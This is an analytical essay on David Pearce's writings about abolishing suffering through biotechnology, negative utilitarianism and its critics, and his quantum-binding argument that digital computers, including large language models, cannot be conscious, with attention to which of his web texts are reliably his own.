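# David Pearce's HedWeb and BLTC writings on AI, consciousness and suffering

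## David Pearce, his websites and the ideas they assume

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that people should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel it. He made the case in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he self-published on the web in 1995 and has added to for three decades. He also writes at length about what consciousness is, and argues that no ordinary digital computer will ever be a conscious subject.

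According to Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a research group that grew out of Pearce's circle, he left Oxford partway through his first degree, has never held a formal academic job, and lives mainly off buying and selling internet domain names. The profile's writer, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, is sympathetic to him, and the two joined the same advisory board in 2021. In 1998 Pearce and Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits on human life. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) described the aim as a "triple S" civilisation of superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness.

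His advisory posts are harder to establish. The biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists him as a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, director of bioethics at Invincible Wellbeing, and an adviser to the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has almost the same list in almost the same words, so the two probably share a source. The word "currently" in an undated biography is also weak evidence that he still holds these posts. Only the Qualia Research Institute post has a firm starting date. Dion (2021) announced it in January of that year in *Welcoming QRI's Board of Advisors*. It is unclear whether he still holds it, because the institute's *The Team* page lists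 past and present helpers together.

The surer description is on CoinDesk's conference page *David Pearce* (2023), which lists him as Director of BLTC Research, his own network of websites. In his posts this year, Pearce (2026) also promotes a new Center for the Abolition of Suffering (CEASE) and thanks a "friend and colleague" for work on it, but he gives himself no title there.

### What the sites hold

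HedWeb is the centre of the collection. Its contents page links the manifesto to dated talks and essays, from *The Abolitionist Project* (2007) to *A Hundred Year Plan To Fix The Problem of Suffering* (2025). The site also has long pieces on antidepressants, MDMA, Huxley's *Brave New World*, reprogramming predators and why anything exists. On a second site, under his own name, Pearce adds interviews, his Quora answers from 2015 to 2026, and his Facebook and X posts, which he gathers into large files. The 2026 file is already as long as a book. The same index gives a total of 167 BLTC websites.

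BLTC originally stood for "Better Living Through Chemistry", a joking play on an old slogan of the chemical company DuPont. According to BLTC Research's *Paradise-Engineering FAQ*, the group kept the letters but dropped the phrase because it understated the moral urgency of the work. BLTC has no formal membership, and its only tenet is that biotechnology should abolish suffering throughout the living world.

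The FAQ also helps explain why there are so many sites. BLTC tells readers who ask "What can I do?" to put up a web page, because it sees the main obstacles to ending suffering as ideological and so counts persuading people online as real work towards the goal. Much of what Pearce publishes is campaign literature, and it is as confident as such writing usually is. BLTC Research's *Mission Statement* calls the blueprint for a world without cruelty "conceptually simple, technically feasible and morally urgent". Those are separate claims. Someone could accept that the project is urgent but doubt that it is feasible, and moral argument would not resolve that doubt.

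### Which texts to cite as his own

Pearce revises his pages freely and publishes no record of the changes, which makes it hard to tell when he wrote something. His 2026 file of posts opens under the heading "January", but further down he comments on a news story of 5 June, mentions that it is July, and advertises an event on 16 November. Most entries have no date, so a reader who cites the file as "January 2026" may be quoting something he wrote in July. His second site has an archive of old websites, in 53 files, which helps with earlier versions but doesn't provide a page-by-page history.

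The authorship of these texts is a bigger worry than their dates. The BLTC book catalogue advertises 2,001 titles, "old, new, and forthcoming", but many are AI-made covers with no finished book behind them. Pearce jokes that he must improve the ratio of books to book covers. A Russian supporter generated one volume, *The Architecture of Light*, from a single prompt to Google's Antigravity software. Pearce calls the result "AI slopaganda", but he wants much more of it and expects such writing to soon overtake the work of human campaigners, including his own.

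Pearce also has pages where he puts a question to about a dozen chatbots, links to their answers and marks some of them "strong" or "weak". The question often asks for the strongest possible version of a view he holds. We would expect persuasive answers whether or not the view is true, so these pages are not independent support for it. Pearce seems to know this. He noted that every model had managed to explain his theory of the quantum mind, but added that the theory might still be "wildly ill-conceived".

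Careful readers are most likely to misattribute the 2026 edition of *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce's main work on superintelligence, which first came out in 2012. HedWeb (2026) hosts both the new edition and the chat log behind it, in which an unnamed user asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the original. Claude writes the essay and says it did so while "preserving Pearce's voice and argumentative architecture". It lists additions including embryo screening, gene editing since CRISPR and a new section on whether large language models are conscious. That section is Claude's reconstruction of how Pearce would respond to language models, though readers could easily take it for his own considered reply. Its presence on HedWeb suggests that he doesn't object to it, but doesn't show that he wrote it.

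*The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) is the safest source to quote, because Springer printed it as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* and no later website edit can alter it. The 2019 interview is nearly as good, since it is dated and an outside publisher ran it first. So is *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), a collection of Pearce's essays with an outside editor. The manifesto is certainly his, but an archived copy would be better evidence of what he believed in 1995. On current AI, there is little choice but to use the social-media files, which are repetitive and full of jokes. The first-person posts in them are good evidence of what he thinks now, but not of when he came to think it.

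### The terms he relies on

Pearce uses "conscious experience" to mean whatever is present when a person is awake or dreaming and absent during dreamless sleep. He doesn't think anyone can define it in simpler terms. He also uses "empirical" to mean "relating to experience", where most scientists would mean "relating to observation of the world". When he writes that digital computers have no access to "the empirical realm", he means that a computer reading a thermometer feels no warmth.

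Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the neutral point between the two. Toothache is below zero, a hot bath after a cold walk is above it, and waiting for a bus on a mild day is close to it. Pearce credits the idea of the zero point to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He often pictures the present human range as −10 to +10 and asks readers which range they would choose for their descendants, such as +70 to +100 or +90 to +100. A version in Astral Codex Ten illustrates his aim. If ordinary moods run from −50 to +50, shifting that range to +50 to +150 would leave just as much room for better and worse days, but none would be bad.

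These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured anything on such a scale. Pearce himself says that there is no "natural" way to trade off different extremes of pain and pleasure. The zero point requires a further assumption, because a person can rank experiences from worst to best without saying where the bad ones stop. Pearce's programme needs that line because its stated goal is to leave no experiences below it.

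Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. The usual comparison is with a mousetrap, which can be made of wood, steel or plastic as long as it catches mice. On this view, pain is roughly whatever registers damage, makes a creature pull away and teaches it to be careful next time. A machine with the right organisation could then be in pain whatever it was made of, an idea philosophers call substrate-neutrality. In the version of functionalism that matters for AI, running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

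In one post Pearce calls himself, "in one sense", a "hardcore computational functionalist", but in the same post he rejects substrate-neutrality. He means that consciousness does something useful for animals, and he points to people with rare brain disorders who can see an object's lines and colours but can't put them together into the object. Substrate-neutrality is the part of functionalism that most functionalists care about and that would allow a conscious computer, so someone who thinks functionalism is false could agree with everything Pearce keeps.

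Pearce also distinguishes physicalism from materialism, which many philosophers treat as synonyms. Physicalism, for him, is the claim that physics fully describes everything that happens. Materialism adds that the stuff physics describes has no experience in it. A materialist and Pearce would agree about the Sun's mass, its temperature and the nuclear reactions that heat it, but disagree about what the reacting matter is in itself. He argues that the equations of physics describe only how matter behaves, so matter could consist of extremely simple experience. He calls this view non-materialist physicalism, a label he borrowed from the philosopher Grover Maxwell, who used it slightly differently.

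Pearce's non-materialist physicalism does not imply that the Sun is conscious. On his account, the Sun may be made of experience without being a subject of experience, much as a crowd is made of people without being a person. He drew this contrast in connection with a debate with the biologist Rupert Sheldrake, who does think the Sun is conscious. Pearce is less committed to the theory than his slogans suggest. He calls it "just my working assumption" and says elsewhere that it may very well be false. He is "highly confident", however, that what we take for the outside world is a simulation that each brain runs for itself.

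In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that matches a human atom for atom and behaves identically but has no experience. If your neighbour's zombie twin stubbed a toe, it would swear and hop about but feel nothing. Philosophers use the thought experiment to ask whether the physical facts about a person determine the facts about experience. If zombies are even possible, they don't, which is a serious problem for physicalism as usually understood.

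Pearce uses the word "zombie" for any information-processing system that is not a unified subject of experience. His examples include Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player, and chatbots such as Claude. None of these is a physical copy of a person, so their existence would not count against physicalism. He ought to deny that the philosophers' zombie, an exact physical copy of a person without experience, is possible, because if matter consists of experience, copying a person's matter would copy the experience too. He often writes "micro-experiential zombie", meaning a system whose smallest parts may each have a speck of experience, but these never combine into a mind. A system can be a zombie however intelligent it is. He counts the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as a subject and a superintelligent digital computer as a zombie.

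### How his claims depend on one another

Pearce's main claims are that biotechnology can and should end suffering, and that experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical world. He also argues that classical digital computers, including every machine that runs today's AI models, cannot be unified subjects of experience, and that superintelligence in the full sense will come from enhanced biological minds working with AI.

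The claim about suffering could be true even if all the others were false. It doesn't even depend on Pearce's own ethics, negative utilitarianism, which puts the reduction of suffering first. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he says that a future of graded bliss "isn't tied to any particular ethical theory", and he names virtue ethics and Buddhism among the outlooks that could accept it. Accepting a future is weaker than having a duty to bring it about, however, and an "imperative" requires the duty. The claim about computers does affect the project's scope, because a programme that worked only on genes would miss any digital minds that could suffer.

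Pearce argues that classical computers cannot be conscious because he thinks they cannot achieve phenomenal binding, the joining of separate features into one experienced scene. A materialist could agree. But his explanation of how brains achieve binding depends on his metaphysics, because he identifies a unified experience with a single quantum state, and that makes sense only if experience is what physics describes.

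Pearce's prediction about superintelligence depends on his claim about computers and also on the premise that exploring consciousness from the inside is a large part of intelligence. Without that premise, a zombie might do everything that matters, and Pearce is "very cautious" about setting an upper limit to what zombies can do. If he is wrong about computers, he loses his main reason for expecting biological minds to stay ahead. Even if he is right, machines might still outthink people at everything except knowing what an experience is like.

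## The case for abolishing suffering through biotechnology

Pearce's case for the abolitionist project has changed little in thirty years. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eliminate unpleasant experience over roughly the next thousand years, and that the last such experience would be "a precisely dateable event". HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of talks he gave in Oxford and elsewhere, cuts the wait to a few centuries and is easier to test. Its argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

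1. Agony is bad by its nature, whoever feels it.
2. Genes strongly influence how much a creature suffers, and better surroundings cannot make up for them.
3. Biotechnology can change those genes.
4. Feelings that range from good to better can guide behaviour as well as pain does now.
5. So we should use biotechnology to end suffering.

To support the first premise, Pearce gives the example of a hand on a hot stove. He calls the agony "intrinsically motivating" but admits that "I ought to move my hand" doesn't follow from it by logic. He then argues that no person, place or moment is special in physics, so if agony is bad when I feel it, it is bad when anyone does. *The Hedonistic Imperative* goes further and treats value as a kind of experience that brains produce, which makes pleasure and pain the standard for judging everything else.

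An egoist could accept that the equations of physics don't single her out and still reject the argument. They don't single out sentient creatures either, and nobody concludes from this that rocks matter as much as pigs. Most readers will agree that other people's agony is bad even without this argument.

The bigger gap is between agony and everything else below hedonic zero. Pearce's examples are toothache, a hand caught in a door and suicidal despair, all of which push other concerns aside while they last, as ordinary boredom does not. The argument from urgency supports ending extreme suffering, but Pearce wants to end mild discontent too. His case for that relies mainly on the claim that we would lose nothing by it, which depends on the fourth premise.

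### Moving the scale

Suppose a person's moods run from −5 to +5 and a genetic change adds 10 to all of them.

| Situation | Mood now | Mood after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a hand | −5 | +5 |
| Waiting for a bus | 0 | +10 |
| Dinner with an old friend | +5 | +15 |

Dinner still ranks above waiting for the bus, which still ranks above the burn, and the gaps between them are unchanged. Choices between gambles also stay the same. A coin toss between the dinner and the burn averages 0 now and +10 after the change, the same as waiting for the bus in each case. This is what Pearce means when he says that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could go on doing so at a much higher level of happiness. He argues that an intelligent creature needs sensitivity to differences, wherever they fall on the scale.

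The arithmetic doesn't establish that a burn felt at +5 would make someone pull her hand off the stove. Pain interrupts whatever else a creature is doing, even if that creature doesn't compare options. If the sudden drop in mood causes the interruption, a fall from +15 to +5 might be enough. But if the feeling has to be below zero, the new person may notice the burn, find it mildly pleasant and carry on with what she was doing. Pearce doesn't settle which is right. In the moral part of the 2007 talk, he asks his audience to assume that something can replace the signalling function of unpleasant experience.

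As evidence, Pearce points to "hyperthymic" people, who are nearly always very happy without being manic. He describes them as energetic, productive and responsive to events. They are a good counterexample to the idea that happy people would be idle, but they still feel pain when they burn themselves. Pearce also points to robots that avoid corrosive acid without feeling anything. These robots show that a damage signal can work without hurting, which supports his fallback of fitting people with "smart" prostheses, but they don't show whether a pleasant signal would work.

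The table also shows why he rejects wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. Rats with these electrodes will stimulate themselves for days, ignoring food and sleep, and never seem to tire of it. For a wirehead, every row would be +15, so there would be no reason to choose one thing over another. Pearce adds that wireheads wouldn't want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them. Uniform bliss from a drug or a gene would have the same defects. He is more favourable to drugs that lift mood but still let it vary, though he doubts that anyone wants to medicate every child from birth.

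A more extreme idea is "utilitronium", matter rearranged to produce as much bliss as physics allows. Pearce (2013), in *Social Media Pre-2014*, argued that classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, requires converting everything into utilitronium. Negative utilitarianism does not require this and is compatible with a flourishing civilisation.

However, Pearce's reservations about uniform bliss are partly about timing. In 2007 he said that his dismissal of wireheading "may be too quick", because machines might one day do all the unpleasant work. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025) he suggests that gradients of bliss "may be only a transitional era" before something very close to pure "hedonium", a near-synonym for utilitronium. He therefore doesn't promise that people will keep their preferences for ever.

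Critics usually cite *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its citizens placid with a drug called soma. Pearce replies that soma would be better than today's antidepressants, but that he wants people to have a naturally high mood without being drugged. An essay on his site under the name Pearce (2026) adds that Huxley's rulers also suppressed autonomy, serious thought and real relationships, and that ending suffering does not require suppressing any of these. Pearce also disputes the claim that suffering builds character, arguing that prolonged low mood tends to produce helplessness and that better mood strengthens motivation.

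These replies answer the objection about placidity better than the one about authenticity. On the shifted scale, a friend's death would still feel good, though less good than most things. The mourner might rank it last and do everything mourners do, but it is doubtful that this would be grief. Pearce says "hedonic dips" could serve as recognition of evil. Someone who thinks a death ought to hurt will still see a loss, and preserving the ranking gives them no reason to change their mind.

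### What the genetics supports

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who are less alike genetically. For well-being, pooled studies put it at roughly 35 to 40 per cent. That supports a strong genetic influence, but it doesn't rule out improving well-being through better surroundings. Height is far more heritable than happiness, yet better food has made whole populations taller.

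Pearce cites the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of mood to drift back to its set-point, as evidence that people's surroundings have little lasting effect on their happiness. He said in 2007 that people paralysed in an accident are typically neither more nor less unhappy six months later than they were before. In the classic 1978 comparison, however, paralysed accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale up to 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group. Later surveys that followed people for years also found lasting falls in well-being after severe disability. People adapt to a great deal, but circumstances matter more than Pearce allows.

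The clearest genetic evidence on physical pain concerns SCN9A, a gene that encodes a sodium channel pain-sensing nerves need to fire. People who inherit two broken copies never feel pain. Geneticists who traced the condition in families from northern Pakistan in 2006 found that all six affected people had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood. The boy who first drew their attention used to put knives through his arms and walk on burning coals as street theatre, and he died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

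So a change in one gene can abolish physical pain, as the third premise requires. But it puts nothing in pain's place, and the injuries show how much pain protects people. Pearce proposes letting parents choose high pain thresholds and high hedonic set-points for their children, rather than switching SCN9A off.

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, is closer to what Pearce has in mind. Doctors noticed her when she needed almost no pain relief after a normally painful hand operation. In 2019 a team led from University College London reported that she had very little anxiety or low mood, healed quickly and had felt little pain all her life. She had a small deletion in a stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT and a common variant in the neighbouring gene, FAAH. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical the body produces, and her anandamide levels were high.

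In 2023 the researchers found that the missing DNA normally helps keep FAAH active, and that without it cells make less of the enzyme. They also found altered activity in more than a thousand other genes in her cells, some linked to wound healing and mood, so it is hard to say which changes account for her good spirits.

Cameron's case is evidence that someone can be cheerful and nearly free of pain and still have a job and a family. But it is poor evidence for the fourth premise, because her genes removed most of a warning signal and there is no sign that a gentler one replaced it. She often learned that she had burned herself from the smell, and severe damage to her hip went unnoticed because it didn't hurt. She also reported lifelong memory lapses.

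Drugs have not reproduced her condition either. One drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme failed to relieve arthritis pain in a clinical trial. Another such drug killed a volunteer in France in 2016, probably by acting on other targets. The Far Out Initiative, which Astral Codex Ten profiled, is named after her mutation and hopes to do better.

Gene editing in people has made progress, though mostly on easier problems than changing mood. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor built to correct his rare mutation. Both treatments target a single gene and make changes that the patient won't pass on to children. Mood depends on a very large number of genetic variants, many of them unknown, each with a tiny effect.

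Edits that children inherit raise further problems, because a mistake would pass to later generations. In May 2025 several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on such edits, while new companies were raising money to research them. Pearce answers worries about consent by saying that every child is already a "unique and untested" genetic experiment.

The 2026 essay makes the science sound further along. It lists the first genome-edited animals with much higher hedonic set-points as a 2025 milestone, but it names no laboratory or paper, so the claim is unsupported until someone does. The essay also leaves open whether current AI systems are conscious, while Pearce's 2025 posts flatly deny that they are. He may not have written all of it. Pearce (2009) was more candid, admitting that he had "glossed over a lot of potential pitfalls and technical challenges".

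Pearce's forecast that people will adopt the technology depends on parents' choices. If parents could choose their child's usual mood, he argues, few would choose a low one, so average mood would rise with each generation. He concedes that this "isn't a rigorous argument". Companies already sell a weak version of this choice by screening embryos with polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects. But parents choosing among a handful of embryos can select only from combinations of their own genes, which can't raise anyone's mood to +15.

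### Wild animals and rescue missions

Most of the suffering Pearce wants to end happens in the wild, where animals usually die young from hunger or predation. To win public support, he looks first to cheap cultured meat, which would undercut factory farming, and then to what he calls weak benevolence, people's willingness to be kind when it costs them little. Most shoppers will choose free-range eggs if battery eggs are only a penny cheaper, but far fewer do if the difference is twenty pence. He thinks people will also choose kindness to wild animals if technology makes it nearly free.

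At the AI for Animals conference in Berkeley in March 2025, Pearce presented a "Blueprint for a Pan-Species Welfare State". The plan is to turn predators into herbivores by editing their genes, and to control populations with contraceptive vaccines and gene drives. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half its young, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the young inherit it, and it can spread even when it harms its carriers. Artificial intelligence would oversee the result, and Pearce expects its "benign surveillance and micro-management" to be able to reach every cubic metre of the planet.

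In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a gene drive to collapse caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within about a dozen generations. A dozen generations of lions would take most of a century, and a plant-eating lion would need different teeth, gut and instincts, which is far more change than a mosquito drive carries. On German television in August 2025, the philosopher Richard David Precht suggested to Pearce that carnivores altered this way might end up as uninterested in sex as the giant panda. The objection has a serious point, because nobody knows what else such a change would alter.

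Pearce acknowledges that removing predators alone would cause a population explosion among their prey and more starvation, so he pairs this with fertility control. To guard against unforeseen damage, he proposes pilot studies in enclosed artificial biospheres before any release, then constant monitoring. This is sensible, but pilot studies can only reveal problems that arise at the scale of the enclosure. A gene drive is designed to spread, so it might be very hard to recall from a continent. For oceans, his plan relies on marine nanorobots, which don't exist.

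In a London talk on 31 May 2025, listed on HedWeb as "Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions", Pearce extended the programme to other planets. He argued that if animals there suffer as ours do, AI from Earth would have to rescue them, because biological humans almost certainly can't reach them. He assumed for the talk that such animals exist, though he leans towards thinking that life is too rare for there to be anyone to rescue.

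Under the plan, machines would determine which alien creatures are in pain, though Pearce believes the machines themselves feel nothing. He says people could build them to detect sentience reliably if they had a sound theory of consciousness. He has a candidate theory, but no one has tested it. Pearce denies that digital minds can suffer, but he has also warned that people who hold this view need to be sure they aren't making a "morally catastrophic error".

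### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism on the grounds that, if reducing suffering comes before everything else, the surest policy might be to kill every creature that can suffer. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), Pearce accepts that a strict negative utilitarian who could end the world painlessly would have to approve of doing so. He replies that nobody could do it painlessly, and that plotting it would fail and cause more distress, so a sensible negative utilitarian should argue against trying. This reply would no longer hold if someone found a quick and certain method.

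Pearce's defence of the abolitionist project is better. BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?* compares the project to research on chronic pain. Killing the patients would end their pain, but nobody takes that as an objection to looking for a cure, because we pursue cures within limits that include a ban on killing people. Strict negative utilitarianism doesn't supply that ban, so the defence works only for people who accept it for other reasons. Pearce accepts this, since he says an abolitionist needn't be "any kind of utilitarian at all".

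Other philosophers have argued that the objection doesn't apply only to Pearce's ethics. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, maintains that it is a mistake to prefer traditional utilitarianism on these grounds, since that theory would seem to favour killing everyone if happier beings could take our place. According to Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, even Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts for classical utilitarianism. Shared objections don't favour either theory over the other, but someone who rejects both can still raise them against negative utilitarianism.

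In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Toby Ord, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, takes Pearce to hold that some amounts of suffering are so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh them. Ord imagines a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the last. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a large enough amount should outweigh agony. To reject this conclusion, Pearce would need a sharp break between two nearly identical pains or between two nearly identical numbers of pinpricks, or a limit on how much good happiness can add.

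Pearce could drop the threshold and say that even a pinprick outweighs any happiness, but he admits that almost everybody would find this absurd. He had already conceded in 2005 that it is "unclear how the intellectual coherence of NU [negative utilitarianism] can be restored", and added that milder versions are "intellectually messy". He can still answer that people in extreme agony sometimes judge that nothing could make it worthwhile, and that the rest of us haven't experienced it. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about agony, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies.

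Ord's main argument is about trades people make in their own lives, such as sprinting for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts three times as heavily as happiness, the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and is therefore forbidden, although everyone would be better off by their own judgment. Thing of Things' *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct* defends this argument, which is hard to answer without denying that people are good judges of such trades.

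Ord was less convincing when he wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* names several who have held it or a similar view, including Thomas Metzinger and Gustaf Arrhenius. It also notes that, under classical utilitarianism, creating extreme suffering would be justified if enough already happy people became happier still.

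None of this refutes the abolitionist project, because someone who thinks that happiness can outweigh agony may still want less agony. But the choice of ethics does affect how much risk is acceptable. If a gene drive went wrong and wiped out all life in the oceans, anyone who values those lives would consider it a catastrophe. A strict negative utilitarian would count only the suffering of the dying animals as a loss, and would have to weigh it against all the future suffering that their extinction prevented.

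## Phenomenal binding and why Pearce calls digital computers zombies

The brain processes different features of a scene in different places. When a red bus drives past, some neurons respond to its colour, others to its edges and others to its movement, but the person watching sees one moving red bus. Neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. Part of the problem is how the brain works out which colour belongs to which shape. Pearce is more interested in why there is one experience rather than many separate ones.

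Pearce often introduces the binding problem through rare disorders. People with akinetopsia cannot see motion. The best-known patient, whom doctors in Munich studied in the early 1980s, had trouble pouring tea because the stream looked frozen and she couldn't see the cup filling. People with simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, so at a football match they might see one player instead of 22. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism* (2014, updated 2016), Pearce imagines a grazing animal with both disorders as a pride of lions approaches. Today it would probably be eaten. But if the rest of its herd had no binding at all, it would be the one to escape, so evolution could have built up binding in small steps.

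These cases show that integrated perception is useful, but they are weaker evidence about unified experience. Akinetopsia removes a feature rather than separating features that belong together, and someone with simultanagnosia still has a unified experience of the one object she sees. The patient R.M. is a closer example. He had damage to both parietal lobes and often saw a letter in the colour of its neighbour, even when he had several seconds to look. All three conditions follow damage to particular brain areas, as we would expect if ordinary neural processing does the binding.

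### The argument in four steps

The clearest statement of Pearce's argument is in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), an interview in which the philosopher Magnus Vinding condensed it and Pearce agreed to every step:

1. A person's experience at any moment is unified.
2. The mind is physical, and not something over and above the physical.
3. So a unified mind must be a unified physical state.
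4. Only quantum-coherent states are unified in the right way.

The argument for the third step is that if an experience is identical with something physical, one experience can't be identical with many separate things. Vinding imagines lighthouses exchanging signals across hundreds of kilometres. Enough of them could carry out any computation, but it is hard to believe that together they would then feel a headache. Pearce thinks neurons are in the same position, because gaps of 20 to 40 nanometres separate them at chemical synapses. Firing at the same time doesn't unite them, just as a pinprick felt by every American at the same instant wouldn't create a continent-sized mind in agony.

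This step assumes that whatever produces a unified experience must itself be unified. But a computer can store a picture of a circle without storing anything circular. Pearce relies on a similar distinction when he says that the content of experience looks classical while its physical "vehicle" is quantum. If the vehicle can differ from the content in that way, it might also be made of many separate parts even though the experience is unified. His best answer is that unity is a fact about the experience itself, not something the experience depicts. That is plausible, though our only evidence for it is introspection.

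The fourth step is less secure. Vinding asked why synchronised electromagnetic fields in the brain wouldn't be enough to unify a mind. Pearce answered by describing an incoherent light source, whose waves vary at random, but Vinding had asked about synchronised fields. Vinding also pointed out that someone could accept the first three steps, stay agnostic about the fourth and still doubt that computers are conscious. But they would need another reason for the doubt, because chips have electromagnetic fields too, and those might unify a mind if the brain's can.

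### Why he makes matter experiential

The four steps don't explain why a unified physical state should feel like anything. Superfluid helium, which flows without friction, behaves as a single quantum state, yet most physicists assume it feels nothing. So Pearce adds the intrinsic nature argument, which he traces to Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington.

Pearce starts from the point that physics describes only how matter behaves. If physicalism is true, our own experience is the one part of the physical world we know from the inside, and Pearce guesses that the rest is experience too. If so, experience never has to arise from matter that lacks it, and what the philosopher David Chalmers named the "Hard Problem" of consciousness disappears. Pearce distinguishes this view from panpsychism, which he takes to say that matter has experiential properties in addition to its physical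 ones. He thinks there is only one set of properties, which physics already describes.

This is a large extrapolation from a small and unusual sample, since the only matter we know from the inside is in working brains. Chalmers also objects that all electrons are identical, so a world built from a few kinds of particle should contain only a few kinds of basic experience. Pearce replies that the basic things are quantum fields, whose many possible values could correspond to many different feelings. But he concedes that we have no "Rosetta stone" for translating a field's values into the smell of coffee.

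The argument also makes binding more urgent, because if every neuron contains a speck of experience, Pearce has to explain why a brain has one unified experience rather than 86 billion separate specks.

### Bits, networks and mini-brains

Pearce asks us to suppose that every 1 and 0 in a computer is a tiny "pixel" of experience. When a program runs, each bit affects the others only through its definite value, so the pixels stay separate. They have to, because the program wouldn't execute properly if its bits entered joint quantum states. Pearce concludes that a computer can work only because it isn't a mind, and he calls it a micro-experiential zombie. A longer program or a faster chip would only give it more pixels.

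He says the same of artificial neural networks, no matter how many connections they have or how well trained they are. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, his slides for a May conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley, Pearce (2026) calls digital mind "an oxymoron" and applies the argument to large language models and even to a complete simulation of a human brain on a digital computer.

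Pearce's argument applies to classical computers, not to all artificial systems. In the interview he says that networks of lab-grown neurons could suffer, and he calls developing "mini-brains" reckless. Quantum computers might be unified subjects too, though he doubts that they would feel pleasure or pain, because he suspects that both depend on the chemistry of carbon and liquid water. He calls this his "best guess".

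His 2014 essay also counts superfluid helium as a subject of experience, along with SQUIDs, the superconducting loops used to measure tiny magnetic fields. Many of today's quantum processors use closely related circuits, so by his test they should already be subjects too, although the essay mentions only "futuristic" quantum computers.

### Schrödinger's neurons

An electron's spin can point up or down, or it can be in a superposition of both, which physicists write as (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2. This doesn't mean that the spin is really up or down and we don't know which. The two components can interfere, as overlapping ripples do, and produce patterns that neither would produce alone. A fuller description of the same state has four terms:

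½ ( |↑⟩⟨↑| + |↓⟩⟨↓| + |↑⟩⟨↓| + |↓⟩⟨↑| )

The first two terms give even odds of finding the spin up or down, and the last two describe the interference. If a passing particle interacts with the electron in a way that depends on its spin, information about the spin leaks into the surroundings and the last two terms shrink almost to zero. This process, called decoherence, leaves what looks like an ordinary coin toss.

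Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions rush in through its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and resting would have all those ions both inside and outside, about 10 nanometres apart, and a collision with any one of them would give its position away. For a single ion that takes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first such collision comes a million times sooner:

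10⁻¹⁴ s ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ s

Tegmark calculated that the electrical pull of nearby ions would destroy a neuron's quantum superposition in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. His figure was 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff place consciousness. Neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire, and thoughts take longer. He concluded that thinking is a classical process because superpositions would disappear more than ten orders of magnitude faster than thoughts occur.

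According to *Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels* (2014), Tegmark's model ignored the real structure of ion channels, and some later estimates for microtubules leave more room for quantum effects. But even a neuron that needed only one ion to fire would fire far too slowly for its superposition to survive.

Pearce accepts that Tegmark's numbers may be roughly right and treats them as a frame rate. A film looks continuous at 24 frames per second, and on his account the mind runs at between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ frames per second. He holds that each frame is a whole experience, a single quantum state that joins the neurons for colour, shape and movement. Because he thinks everything physical is experiential, he can't say, as a materialist can, that such a brief state feels like nothing.

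He calls the conjecture "Schrödinger's neurons", after the physicist's imaginary cat that is both alive and dead. The conjecture needs no new physics, whereas Penrose and Hameroff propose a new law under which superpositions collapse. Pearce adds that their theory wouldn't solve the binding problem even if true, since it might give us only 86 billion separate quantum neurons. In his 2025 posts on HedWeb, he notes that the neuroscientist Christof Koch has recently taken an interest in superpositions, or "cat states", as a solution to binding.

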